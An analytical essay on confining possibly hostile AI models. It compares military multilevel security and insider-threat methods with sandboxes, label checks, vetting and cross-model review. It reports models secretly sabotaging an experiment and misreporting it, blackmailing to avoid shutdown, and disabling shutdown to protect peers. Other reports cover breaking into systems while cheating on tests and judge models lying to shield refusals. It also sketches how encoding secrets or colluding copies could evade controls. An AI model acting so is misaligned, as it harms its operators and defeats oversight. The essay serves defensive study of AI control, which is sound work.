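Guillotine's weak point is the detector. The hypervisor can enforce a decision to cut the model off, but a separate component has to decide that the model is misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues treat that component as a black box, though they suggest candidates such as programs that screen the model's answers or examine its internal activity. None of these resembles a kernel that engineers can show to be correct. Guillotine is also still a proposal and needs new processors, so an operator can't simply install it.

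Kairos works with existing agents and adds about two milliseconds to each file operation or network request. On the AgentDojo benchmark, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%, while the agent completed as many harmless tasks as before. When Kairos refused everything its policy didn't clearly allow, the agent completed only 42.7% of the harmless tasks.

Those tests involved planted instructions. Kairos judges whether data may leave by trying to recognise where it came from, and Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise it. But a hostile model could encode a secret before sending it. Kairos would still stop the message at the boundary, but might then release it. An operator can avoid this weakness by giving everything the agent sends the combined label of everything it has read, as in the strict secrecy test, and accepting the lost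 work.

Airlock covers some of what Kairos leaves out, because its protection still holds if the agent breaks into the operating system around it. This protection mainly slows the system down. On a development board that only approximates the intended hardware, file operations and short messages slowed by less than 15%, while large network transfers lost at least half their speed. Airlock also depends on the supervisor's virtual machine, which contains an operating system kernel, policy software, and storage and network services. If any of these mishandles a request from the agent, the policy no longer holds. Airlock's trusted parts are almost certainly far larger than MITRE's demonstration kernel, which had about 1,000 instructions.

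All three designs also rely on hardware that works as its makers say. The Multics processor did not, because of a modification that Honeywell applied everywhere. A model that can search software for flaws can presumably search processors too.

### Kernels with machine-checked proofs

Engineers have known for decades how to build smaller and better-tested cores. The Air Force stopped work on a new Multics kernel in August 1976, but Karger and Schell point to later kernels for VAX and x86 computers as evidence that the approach works. More recent projects, such as seL4, have added machine-checked proofs. Mickens and colleagues recommend such a proof for Guillotine's hypervisor, but in 2025 they called verified software "notoriously labor-intensive".

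AI may change that. Models now write machine-checked proofs of difficult research mathematics, and much of the labour in verifying a kernel goes into writing similar proofs. If the proof checker is sound and well protected, an operator could even accept a proof about the kernel written by the model it will confine.

It is not yet clear that AI has made kernels easier to verify in practice. A fair test would compare the total effort of verifying a kernel with and without AI, including repeating the work whenever the code changes. The newest designs do not yet show the benefit, since Kairos and Airlock both assume that their trusted software is correct.

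Cheaper proofs would also reduce only part of the cost, because people still have to decide what the kernel should guarantee. A proof about source code does not cover a trap door that the compiler adds, so either the proof has to extend to the binary code or the operator has to trust the compiler. The proof also describes an idealised processor and may leave out how long operations take, which a program can use as a covert channel to leak information. Price was not the only obstacle in the past. Karger and Schell report that manufacturers blamed customers for refusing to pay for high security, while customers said nobody had offered it to them in an ordinary product.

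## How much malice to assume, and what it costs

The panel that described the Trojan horse in 1972 assumed that an enemy might have written any program outside a small protected core. When the Department of Defense turned this idea into rules for buying computers in the 1980s, it assumed more malice in some settings than in others. It required little defence against hostile programs on a computer whose users could all see everything on it, but a great deal on one that held war plans and also served clerks with low clearances. It also required less where it had reason to believe that nobody had planted malicious code in the software. Companies that run AI models might want a similar scale, because strict confinement prevents so much useful work.

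### The Orange Book grades

The Department of Defense (1985) defined seven grades in the Orange Book. Each grade from C1 upward adds requirements to those of the grade below.

| Grade | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| D | None; the product failed to earn a higher grade |
| C1 | Owner-set permissions |
| C2 | Records that trace actions to individual users |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory rules |
| B2 | Mandatory rules for every subject and object, a formal model of the policy and an analysis of covert channels |
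| B3 | A core that meets Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor |
| A1 | The same functions as B3, with formal verification of the design |

The department expected C1 systems to serve cooperative people working at the same security level. Protection against Trojan horses begins at B1, the first grade with mandatory rules. Near the top, the grades differ more in the evidence that a system works than in what it does. An A1 system has no functions beyond those of a B3 system, but its buyer has better reason to believe that the design is right.

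Even A1 did not require any proof about the program code. Lipner (2015) recalls in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that drafts included a further grade, A2, for systems with verified code. The final version kept the idea only in a speculative section called "beyond A1".

### Matching the grade to the gap

To choose a grade for a particular site, administrators used the DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985), known as the Yellow Book. They rated the system's most sensitive data and its least cleared user on scales from 0 to 7, then subtracted:

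risk index = data rating − user rating

A user with no clearance rates 0, one with a Confidential clearance rates 2, and one with a Secret clearance rates 3. Secret data rates 3, but Top Secret data rates 5, because officials defined the loss of Secret data as "serious damage" to national security and the loss of Top Secret data as "exceptionally grave damage". Compartments can add one or two points.

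Suppose a headquarters keeps Top Secret war plans on a computer that clerks with Confidential clearances also use. The risk index is 5 − 2 = 3. The minimum grade then depends on whether the environment is "closed", meaning roughly that the organisation has protected its software against planted malice, or "open":

| Risk index | Open environment | Closed environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B1 | B1 |
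| 2 | B2 | B2 |
| 3 | B3 | B2 |
| 4 | A1 | B3 |

The headquarters needs a B3 system if its environment is open and a B2 system if it is closed. If it investigated the clerks and gave them Secret clearances, the index would fall to 2, and B2 would be enough in either environment. If the headquarters let people with no clearance use the system, the index would rise to 5, and the Center believed that no existing technology could protect an open system with a gap that wide.

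Anyone who receives output that nobody has reliably reviewed counts as a user. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985) gives the example of a system with Secret data and Confidential users, which has an index of 1. If the system also sends unreviewed reports to uncleared people, they become indirect users and the index rises to 3. Customers who receive unreviewed email replies from an AI agent are indirect users too. The relevant gap is between the most secret data the agent can read and the least trusted person it can write to.

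The index leaves out how badly an enemy wants the data and how important the system's mission is, because the Center could not apply these factors uniformly. Landwehr and Lubbes (1985) judged a draft of the scheme too simple for the Navy's systems and proposed a more comprehensive method.

### Open and closed environments

An environment was closed only if the people who wrote and maintained its applications had clearances high enough to justify presuming that they had planted no malicious code. The organisation also had to control software changes well enough to keep such code out before and during use.

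The clearance requirement was fairly mild, since a programmer with a Secret clearance could write software for a Top Secret system. The DoD Computer Security Center relied on clearances because it had few other ways to judge what application software would do, and it thought it impractical to build all such software to the standard of a security kernel. It considered most systems open.

In a closed environment, the main remaining danger was that someone might exploit an accidental programming error. The Center reasoned that B2 systems were already much less exposed to such errors, so it allowed them to cover a wider gap. The relaxation made no difference at an index of 1 or 2. It let a closed site use a system with less evidence that it enforced the mandatory rules, but the site's programs still had to obey those rules, including the star property.

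The second condition also limited what users could type. If they could enter their own programs, nobody could keep malicious code out, so a closed system might let them run only fixed jobs, such as sending a message.

### What could earn a model the same relaxation

Most AI agents would fail the second condition because of prompt injection, which puts them in an open environment no matter how well their developers trained them. A model that only sorts an organisation's own inspection records is more likely to qualify.

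The first condition does not carry over well either. Clearing every engineer at an AI company would make deliberate sabotage less likely, but loyal engineers can still train a misaligned model, so an operator needs evidence about the model itself.

Some of that evidence could come from the training data. A developer can make it harder for an outsider to plant a hidden trigger by screening the data, recording who supplied it and confirming that nobody has altered the finished network. These checks are more realistic for a small model trained on selected records than for a large one trained on much of the internet. Even complete knowledge of the data does not show what goals the model learned from it.

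Behavioural tests are easier to run. If a model with failure rate p takes n independent tests that resemble its real work, the chance that it does nothing wrong in any of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, an operator can therefore be fairly confident that the model fails fewer than about 3 tasks in 10,000.

This is good evidence about carelessness but weak evidence about hostility, because a model that behaves well until it sees a trigger phrase, or until it concludes that nobody is testing it, will pass all 10,000 tests. In the audit by Treutlein and colleagues, the saboteurs had no training in concealment. Models also judge whether a situation is real, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it broke into a live system that it had decided was a simulation.

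Inspecting a model's internals might reveal what it would do in untested situations. But nobody can yet work out all of a model's behaviour this way, so an inspection that finds no hidden goal does not show that the model has none.

As of late 2026, no combination of these methods justifies assuming that a capable model is free of malice, but they can justify smaller concessions. For example, an operator might let a well-tested model make reversible changes without asking a person each time, while keeping the label checks and the sandbox.

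A persistent model may attack whatever keeps it from finishing a task, so it may need a strong sandbox even if there is good evidence that it is not hostile. The Yellow Book did not have to consider this problem, because an accidental bug does nothing until a person exploits it. By OpenAI's account, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to cheat on a test, yet they found and exploited the weaknesses themselves.

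### What the military paid

Anderson's panel estimated that the lack of multilevel systems cost the Air Force $100 million a year. At that rate, the total over 25 years would have been $2.5 billion before inflation. The Department of Defense spent several billion dollars on research over a similar period, which would have been a reasonable investment if the research had produced widely used systems, but it produced very few.

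The Secure Communications Processor, or SCOMP, was the first system to earn an A1 grade. According to Walker, the Air Force started the project in 1975, and Honeywell won the contract with a modified minicomputer. The kernel had about 10,000 lines of code, and the trusted software outside it had about 10,000 more. The verification tools were slow and could not handle the whole specification, so engineers did much of the analysis by hand. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never recovered its costs. When the company moved SCOMP to newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that the market for an A1 system would be at most 5% larger than for a B3 system, and Honeywell dropped the formal verification.

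Lipner reports that by 1990 only SCOMP and Multics had completed evaluation as general-purpose operating systems at B2 or above. Digital Equipment cancelled its A1 candidate that year, after successful customer trials, because too few people would buy it. Evaluation could take years, and by then the hardware was slow and expensive compared with ordinary products. Government buyers would ask for strong security and then waive the requirement, which shrank the market further.

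Even a project that finished its software needed a lot of labour. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, reports that the trusted computing base of LOCK, the system on which the military mail guard ran, took 211,000 hours of work, or roughly 100 people working for a year. The developers completed their proofs and delivered a product but never finished the A1 evaluation. The software was hard to move to newer computers, and the NSA did not want to pay for the process again.

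Smith also found that formal assurance missed many ordinary faults. During 90 days of work on the mail guard, the testing team found far more flaws than the assurance team, which looked only for certain kinds. Schell told Smith that other A1 projects had completely different figures and that LOCK's developers must have followed the process incorrectly. Smith disagrees, and notes that Schell had no documents to support the comparison. With so few A1 projects, the typical cost is difficult to know.

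Adept-50's security rules inconvenienced its users. The high-water mark raised the label of each new file, and Schaefer recalls that the list of people allowed to read the file also shrank to those who could read everything its author had opened during the session. If an officer opened one file shared with Ann and Bob and another shared with Bob and Carol, only Bob and the officer could read a new file. After a user opened a few more files, the list often contained a single name. Some users could not reopen a file they had just closed.

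The same creep affected programs. A database or window manager that served everyone could accumulate so many labels that no ordinary user was allowed to see its output. Designers then exempted it from the rules by adding it to the trusted computing base, which made that base larger, more expensive to evaluate and harder to trust.

From 1989 to 1999, Britain's Royal Air Force spent £500 million on a system to manage stores at 80 bases. It had one database for ordinary supplies such as jet fuel, another for Secret items such as nuclear bombs, and a one-way device between them. The requirements kept changing, partly because the classification rules were relaxed after the Cold War ended. Staff eventually noticed that nearly all the remaining Secret information was in documents that never changed, such as bomb manuals, so they put it on a CD and locked the CD in a safe. The Secret half of the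 design turned out to be unnecessary, though most of the £500 million would presumably have been spent on managing supplies even without multilevel security.

As computers became cheaper, most government systems went back to handling a single classification level each. An official may now have one screen and keyboard, with a switch between a Secret network and an unclassified one, which replaces Karger's walk between huts. Strict rules also led people to avoid the secure equipment. During the coronavirus pandemic, British ministers held cabinet meetings over Zoom, because the government's encrypted video terminals were classified and ministers were not allowed to take them home.

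Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, and that mandatory security was a dead end that diverted researchers and manufacturers. He had tried to sell the idea himself, and was the manager who cancelled Digital Equipment's system.

### Where mandatory rules succeeded

That judgement holds for multilevel operating systems but is too harsh on mandatory rules in general. The NSA built SELinux, a set of mandatory controls for Linux that uses type enforcement. Linux distributions used it to separate services, so that an attacker who took over a web server did not also control the other programs on the machine. Android, the most popular operating system in the world, now includes SELinux, although Lipner thought few people outside national security used it.

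Microsoft added integrity levels to Windows in Vista. It ran its web browser at the lowest level, so malicious code that arrived through the browser could not alter most files. Microsoft left out Biba's rule against reading less reliable data, because enforcing it would have interrupted users with even more confirmation prompts. By default, the same malicious code can still read and steal most of the user's files.

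These controls succeeded partly because they were designed to do less. They mostly protect the operating system from tampering, the system's maker writes the policy, and ordinary users never have to label a document. They also have no A1 proof. Phones and laptops show that a system can treat unknown programs as possibly hostile without ruining the product. This is weaker evidence about AI agents, because an agent may need to read whatever its user can read, while a phone app usually needs only a few kinds of data.

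### Lost work against possible harm

Some operators will object that designing for the worst case wastes most of a model's usefulness if most models are not hostile. Every operator is certain to lose some usefulness, while only the few running a hostile model benefit. In tests of label checks, agents often completed far fewer tasks, and the tasks they no longer completed included many that people want most.

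The argument for assuming malice is that nobody can currently rule out hostility, and some harm is permanent. An operator can restore a deleted file from a backup but cannot make a published secret private again. The risk is also hard to spread. If a company runs 10,000 copies of a hostile model, all 10,000 are hostile, so it can't rely on the other copies to offset the damage from one, as honest employees might offset the damage from a dishonest colleague.

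A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let p be the probability that the model is hostile, L the loss it would cause under light controls, s the share of that loss that strict controls would prevent, and C the value of the work that strict controls would sacrifice. Strict controls are worth their cost when

p × s × L > C.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company gets $10 million of work a year from a model and would lose 40% of it under strict controls, so the cost of the controls, C, is $4 million. A hostile model would cause a loss of $500 million, and strict controls would prevent 90% of that loss. The break-even probability of hostility is 4 / (0.9 × 500), or about 0.9%, so someone who puts the chance of hostility at 5% should accept the strict controls, but someone who puts it at 0.1% should not.

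| Illustrative case | Work sacrificed | Loss if hostile | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $4 million | $500 million | 0.9% |
| Cheaper controls | $0.6 million | $500 million | 0.13% |
| Catastrophic loss | $4 million | $100 billion | 0.004% |

In the last case, strict controls are worthwhile even if only one model in 22,500 is hostile. No test can show that the probability is lower than that. Running one model 100,000 times provides evidence about how often that model misbehaves, but not about how often training produces a model that hides its goals. People who expect catastrophic losses will therefore favour strict controls whatever the test results. Their opponents can fairly reply that a large enough imagined loss would justify any restriction, including not using the model at all, which has drawbacks too.

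The calculation also assumes that operators will use the controls, and the military's experience suggests that many won't. Suppose strict controls prevent 90% of the harm but only 20% of operators accept them, while moderate controls prevent 60% and 80% of operators accept them. If the operators face equal risks, the strict controls prevent 18% of the total harm and the moderate ones prevent 48%. This favours a moderate standard for general use, but not for an operator whose single model could cause a catastrophe, because that operator's choice determines most of the risk.

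Operators can also reduce the possible loss, which is easier to estimate than the probability of hostility. If the company in the example lowers the loss from $500 million to $50 million by moving its most sensitive records out of the model's reach, the break-even probability rises from 0.9% to 8.9%. Lighter controls then become reasonable for many more models. The Yellow Book worked the same way. A headquarters that took the Top Secret plans off its shared computer could accept a lower grade without learning anything new about its software.

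## The human insider as a rival model

Organisations investigate people before hiring them and then give them fairly broad access, rarely confining them as multilevel security confines a text editor. They divide sensitive jobs among several people, keep logs, and dismiss or prosecute anyone who abuses their position. Security staff use the term "insider threat" for the danger that someone will misuse access the organisation knowingly gave them. Several AI companies now think of a possibly hostile model in this way. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* compared such a model to a trusted coworker who starts working against the company. Google DeepMind (2026) plans to treat its own untrusted agents like potential rogue employees who already have access to the office.

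### James Anderson's second report

James Anderson wrote the 1972 report that described the Trojan horse, and eight years later his company produced an early study of insiders. The 1972 report was about people who try to get data they have no clearance for. If everyone on a system has clearance for everything on it, Anderson wrote then, the threat from inside disappears "by definition". James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) also covers the people whom that definition leaves out. It asks whether the attacker may use the computer, and whether they may use the particular data or program:

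- In external penetration, the attacker may not use the computer at all.
- In internal penetration, they may use the computer but not the data.
- In misfeasance, they may use both, and they abuse this permission.

Mandatory rules can stop internal penetration but not misfeasance, which involves only accesses the rules permit. The 1980 report therefore predicted that better access controls would make logs more important, because logs would be almost the only way to detect actions that were "authorized but excessive".

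The proposed method compares each user with their own past. A program records how much data a user normally reads, how long their sessions last and when they log on. Once a day it reports any session in which a measurement is more than 2.58 standard deviations from that user's average. If the measurements follow a bell curve, this happens in about 1% of sessions. Hours of use get a separate score. Let Aᵢ be the usual number of logons in hour i, and Bᵢ the number on the day under review. Then

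score = Σ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)², summed over the 24 hours.

Five sample users scored 0, 8, 11, 41 and 107, and a security officer would probably look into the last two.

The 1980 method works best against a "masquerader", who uses someone else's password and so adds unusual activity to that person's log. It is weaker against a legitimate user, since no statistical test will detect someone who copies two extra records. It fails against a "clandestine" user, who takes control of the machine and turns off the logging, much as Karger and Schell reset the dates on the Multics programs they had altered. The method therefore still needs the protected core recommended in the 1972 report.

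The 1972 report required the system to refuse every forbidden access because any program might be hostile. In the 1980 report, however, Anderson assumed that most use was "benign and proper", so a security office could concentrate on 50 to 100 cases at a time, some chosen at random.

This method is hard to apply to AI agents. The 1980 report acknowledges that a user who works at every hour has no abnormal hours, and many agents work around the clock. What they read also changes with every task, so a wide range of behaviour looks normal.

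### Security against outsiders and insiders

In 2025 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguished two kinds of security. The first protects companies from outsiders with fixed, automatic limits. Nothing a Facebook user types into a post should give them access to a stranger's private messages. Amazon lets its cloud customers run any code they like, but that code should not be able to open another customer's private storage. These limits work without any employee having to notice something or make a decision.

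The same companies can't control their engineers this way, because engineers have to change the software and sometimes the machines that hold users' data. A company may instead require a second engineer to approve a dangerous command or review new code. These checks depend on people, but a company has fewer engineers than users. It can also fire an engineer it catches testing its defences, so the engineer can't keep trying until something works.

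In these terms, a Trojan horse has an insider's access, but the Bell-LaPadula rules treat it as an outsider. Shlegeris thinks AI agents will be harder to secure than human insiders or outsiders, because they need an insider's broad access and, like outsiders, they outnumber the people guarding against them. Security staff at AI companies often told him they would give agents a small, locked-down set of tools, but he guessed that agents doing an engineer's job would need much more than that.

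Several people who replied doubted that agents need so much access. One pointed out that human developers would also work faster with full control of a company's live servers, yet most companies don't give it to them. Another guessed that a company could get 80% of the benefit from 20% of the access and let the agent ask for more. A third noted that a person would quit a job that required a new permission for every step, but an agent wouldn't. A systems administrator suggested separating the machines that run the model from the tools it uses. If the model then affected the machines it runs on in an unexpected way, staff could investigate it as they would an outside attack.

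Others rejected the comparison with employees altogether. They saw AI as a tool like a script, whose good behaviour a company can enforce. Someone answered that models sometimes delete security checks they were told to leave alone.

Tests of Flowsh, the shell that tracks labels, partly support both sides. Narrow access was enough for jobs that used only Trusted data, but the agent usually failed when a job combined Untrusted and High data, which is closer to an engineer's usual work. If the agent can ask for more access, security depends on whoever answers the requests, and users of coding agents already approve almost all of them.

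### Personnel security for models

Paul Martin once headed the British agency that advised on protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. Their *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argues that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". They want specialists in personnel security and AI to work together, because few people in either field think about the other's problem.

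Martin and Mercer divide protection into measures taken before and after an organisation decides to trust someone. Before deployment, tests of a model's honesty could replace an interview, and the developer's documentation could serve as a CV. A body such as AISI might keep something like a criminal record for models. After deployment, models from different vendors could check each other's work, as colleagues do. Most known human insiders turned against their employer after joining it. A model might also change after deployment, through a planted instruction, new data or a long series of well-meant edits to its prompts. They admit that the evidence behind personnel security is limited even for people.

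*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argues that US government agencies should treat misaligned AI as an insider risk. Official definitions of insider risk require authorised access and the possibility of harm, whether or not anyone intends it. Models on the military's classified networks meet both conditions, but most of the rules refer to "a person" or "personnel" and may not cover models. The government reviews its cleared staff continuously and monitors user activity on all classified networks.

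For models, the memorandum recommends three measures:

- Test each model adversarially in conditions like those of its actual job.
- Monitor it for as long as it is in use, and block misaligned actions.
- Add controls that prevent harm even if the model evades the tests and the monitoring.

The last recommendation comes close to the assumption behind the Trojan horse. The memorandum also calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This may be true of the harm, but defences that work against people may not work against models.

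Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, worries more about influence than about stolen files. Kim Philby spied for the Soviet Union while running the MI6 section that worked against Soviet intelligence, so he could affect what his British colleagues believed about the enemy. An AI agent that selects and ranks reports before an analyst reads them has similar influence. Graves recommends that each agency have a counterintelligence officer who tracks which data each model has used and which analyses it has shaped. The officer would review a model again whenever its training, mission or the known threats changed. If a model proved unreliable, the agency would have to work out which past judgements to reopen, as it does after catching a spy.

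A damage assessment of this kind is a valuable addition to multilevel security, which has no equivalent. Bell-LaPadula labels can show that an analysis drew on Secret reports, but they can't show whether a model left out the most important one.

### Motives and deterrents

Counterintelligence officers look for people who need money, hold a grudge or are open to blackmail. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his salary, and a financial investigation helped catch him. Investigators can't check an AI model this way because it has no personal finances.

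Models can still act on something like convictions. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, simulated a laboratory in which a model had objected to an experiment and the project's leader had overruled it. Most of the 12 models tested sometimes interfered with the experiment but nearly always told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro often sabotaged it secretly. In one run it replaced the key data with zeros and reported that everything had gone well. The researchers had searched for situations that would produce such behaviour, and Gemini often suspected a test, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would happen in real workplaces.

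The insider comparison fits Gemini's behaviour better than the Trojan horse does, because no outside author told the model to sabotage anything. It is less helpful for designing a defence, because investigators can look for debts or grievances in a person's life but have no comparable list of warning signs for a model. The Trojan-horse approach doesn't need such a list, since its rules apply whatever the motive.

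The two approaches differ more sharply on deterrence. Employees behave well partly because they could lose their jobs or go to prison, and this works even when nobody is watching. An operator can withdraw or retrain a model, but nobody has shown that this prospect restrains models, and it might give a misaligned one a reason to hide its goals. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair after reading in a fictional company's email that he planned to shut it down that afternoon. Anthropic has since reported a blackmail rate "near zero" for a later Claude model, which it attributes to better training and not to any penalty.

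Martin and Mercer suggest deterring the outsiders who might plant or manipulate a model. This could discourage some prompt injection and tampering with training data, but it has no effect on goals that a model picked up in training. Legal threats can deter Harry but not his text editor. A model is much like the editor in this respect, and a misaligned one may have no person behind it to deter.

### Vetting a model

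*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) accepts thorough vetting as evidence that a company's staff are safe, but warns that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk, especially from foreign agents. Robert Hanssen, who worked in FBI counterintelligence, spied for Moscow for over two decades. Routine checks did not catch him, and the FBI identified him with evidence from a Russian source.

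In some ways a model is easier to investigate than Hanssen was. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* compares human spies in an AI company with "schemers", misaligned models that secretly work against it. Spies can make plans at home, look things up in private and get help from a foreign government, but a company can control nearly everything a model sees. It can also offer the model a fake opportunity to misbehave, erase its memory of the test and try again with a different version, which it can't do with an employee.

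Researchers can look inside a model too. Graves describes a tool from Anthropic that translates Claude's internal activity into ordinary language. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the tool indicated that the model was considering how to avoid detection. This is better evidence than a polygraph provides, though the translation is incomplete.

The insider comparison is strongest on vetting, because the evidence about a model, like the evidence about a person, comes from its history and behaviour, and someone has to keep it up to date. This evidence is not proof. The military confined a program when it could neither prove the program trustworthy nor vet its authors, and operators can likewise confine a model that has passed every test.

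### One employee or a thousand copies

A personnel file describes one person, but it is less clear what a model's file should describe, because a company may run thousands of copies at once and replace them all with an updated version a month later. Vetting the old version provides only limited evidence about the new one.

One reply to Shlegeris illustrates a practical difference between human insiders and AI agents. A company can dismiss one of 100 developers who keeps adding insecure code and lose 1% of its team, but if one of 100 agents running the same model does this, the company may have to apply the remedy to all 100. Someone who found a Trojan horse in one copy of Harry's editor would likewise delete every copy. But a planted email may mislead only the agent that read it, and closing that conversation may be enough. A log should therefore record the model's version and the conversation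 as well as the user for whom the agent acted.

Agents could also act much faster and on a larger scale than a rogue employee, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026). Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, says in the article that his team borrows from insider-threat work but that "AI is systematically different from humans".

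Suppose 10,000 agents each take 500 actions a day. If a log analyser flags 1% of those actions, as the 1980 threshold roughly would, security staff will get 50,000 reports a day. An office that could follow 100 cases at a time could not read them all. Redwood Research adds that a schemer could hide a few catastrophic actions among many harmless ones. Computer-enforced rules handle this volume much better, which is an argument for treating agents as software.

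Human spies keep one advantage over AI models, physical access to the hardware. A model without a robot body needs to persuade someone to handle the hardware for it.

### Copies that are hostile together

Dividing duties among employees works because a company can usually trust most of them. Redwood Research considers it very unlikely that even 10% of a company's employees are spies. If a spy submits malicious code and can't choose who reviews it, the reviewer is probably honest. But if one copy of a model is scheming, other copies may well be scheming too, since they have the same training. In that case, having one copy review another may provide almost no protection.

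This can be put into numbers. Let p be the probability that an author is hostile, and assume the same probability for the reviewer. Let ρ be the correlation between the two, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are always hostile together. Then

P(both hostile) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

The table uses p = 5% as an illustration.

| Author and reviewer | ρ | Both are hostile | Reviewer is hostile, if the author is |
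|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected people | 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| Two models with partly shared origins | 0.25 | 1.4% | 29% |
| Two copies that always share their goals | 1 | 5% | 100% |

In the last row, extra reviewers make no difference, because if one copy is hostile, a hundred copies can approve its work as easily as one can. In practice, extra copies may help a little, since a model can behave badly in one situation and well in another.

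Nobody has measured ρ for hostility. The available studies measure whether models make the same honest mistakes:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes were more alike when the models came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. More accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.
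- *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.25 when pairs of open-weight models judged whether claims were true.

The figures differ partly because the tasks differ. A surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation. All three studies suggest that a second model is less independent than it looks, but they don't show that models from different developers would share a hostile goal.

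In an experiment closer to the problem, Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example to help with mass surveillance. The models had to judge whether Claude had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was always no. They were told that a "no" would be used to train future models not to refuse. Five Claude models gave the wrong answer in 62% to 86% of cases, compared with 1% to 14% for four models from other developers.

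The Claude judges understood the transcripts well enough. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the correct answer would encourage refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's rate of wrong answers fell from 74% to 3%. The judges seem to have lied to protect behaviour they approved of, without prior arrangement with the model they were judging. A stricter definition of following instructions considerably reduced wrong answers but did not eliminate them. The researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to care about, so other developers' models might do the same on different subjects.

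Models may also protect each other more directly. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models it tested sometimes worked against their users to protect another model, for instance by making deliberate errors or disabling a shutdown process.

Copies can be useful reviewers when they have no such reason to cover for each other. In Vaid's experiments on cheating that spreads among agents, a reviewer running the same model rejected nearly every cheat. A second copy can therefore help guard against carelessness, but an operator who suspects hostility can't rely on it. Using models from different vendors, as Martin and Mercer suggest, should help, though nobody can yet estimate how much.

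Researchers at Redwood Research guess that there is roughly an 80% chance that foreign governments will try to steal AI technology, and roughly a 25% chance of scheming models. If both exist, the researchers consider schemers the more serious problem, partly because copies of a model could collude. They expect many defences against spies to help against schemers, but not to be sufficient.

The Trojan horse is a better comparison than the human insider when one AI model checks another's work. In the 1970s, the reference monitor was a separate component that the people who wrote the suspect program had no part in building. Nobody would have used one copy of a suspect editor to inspect another. A company that has an AI model check another's work needs a similar separation, and buying the second model from a different vendor achieves only part of it if both learned from much the same data.
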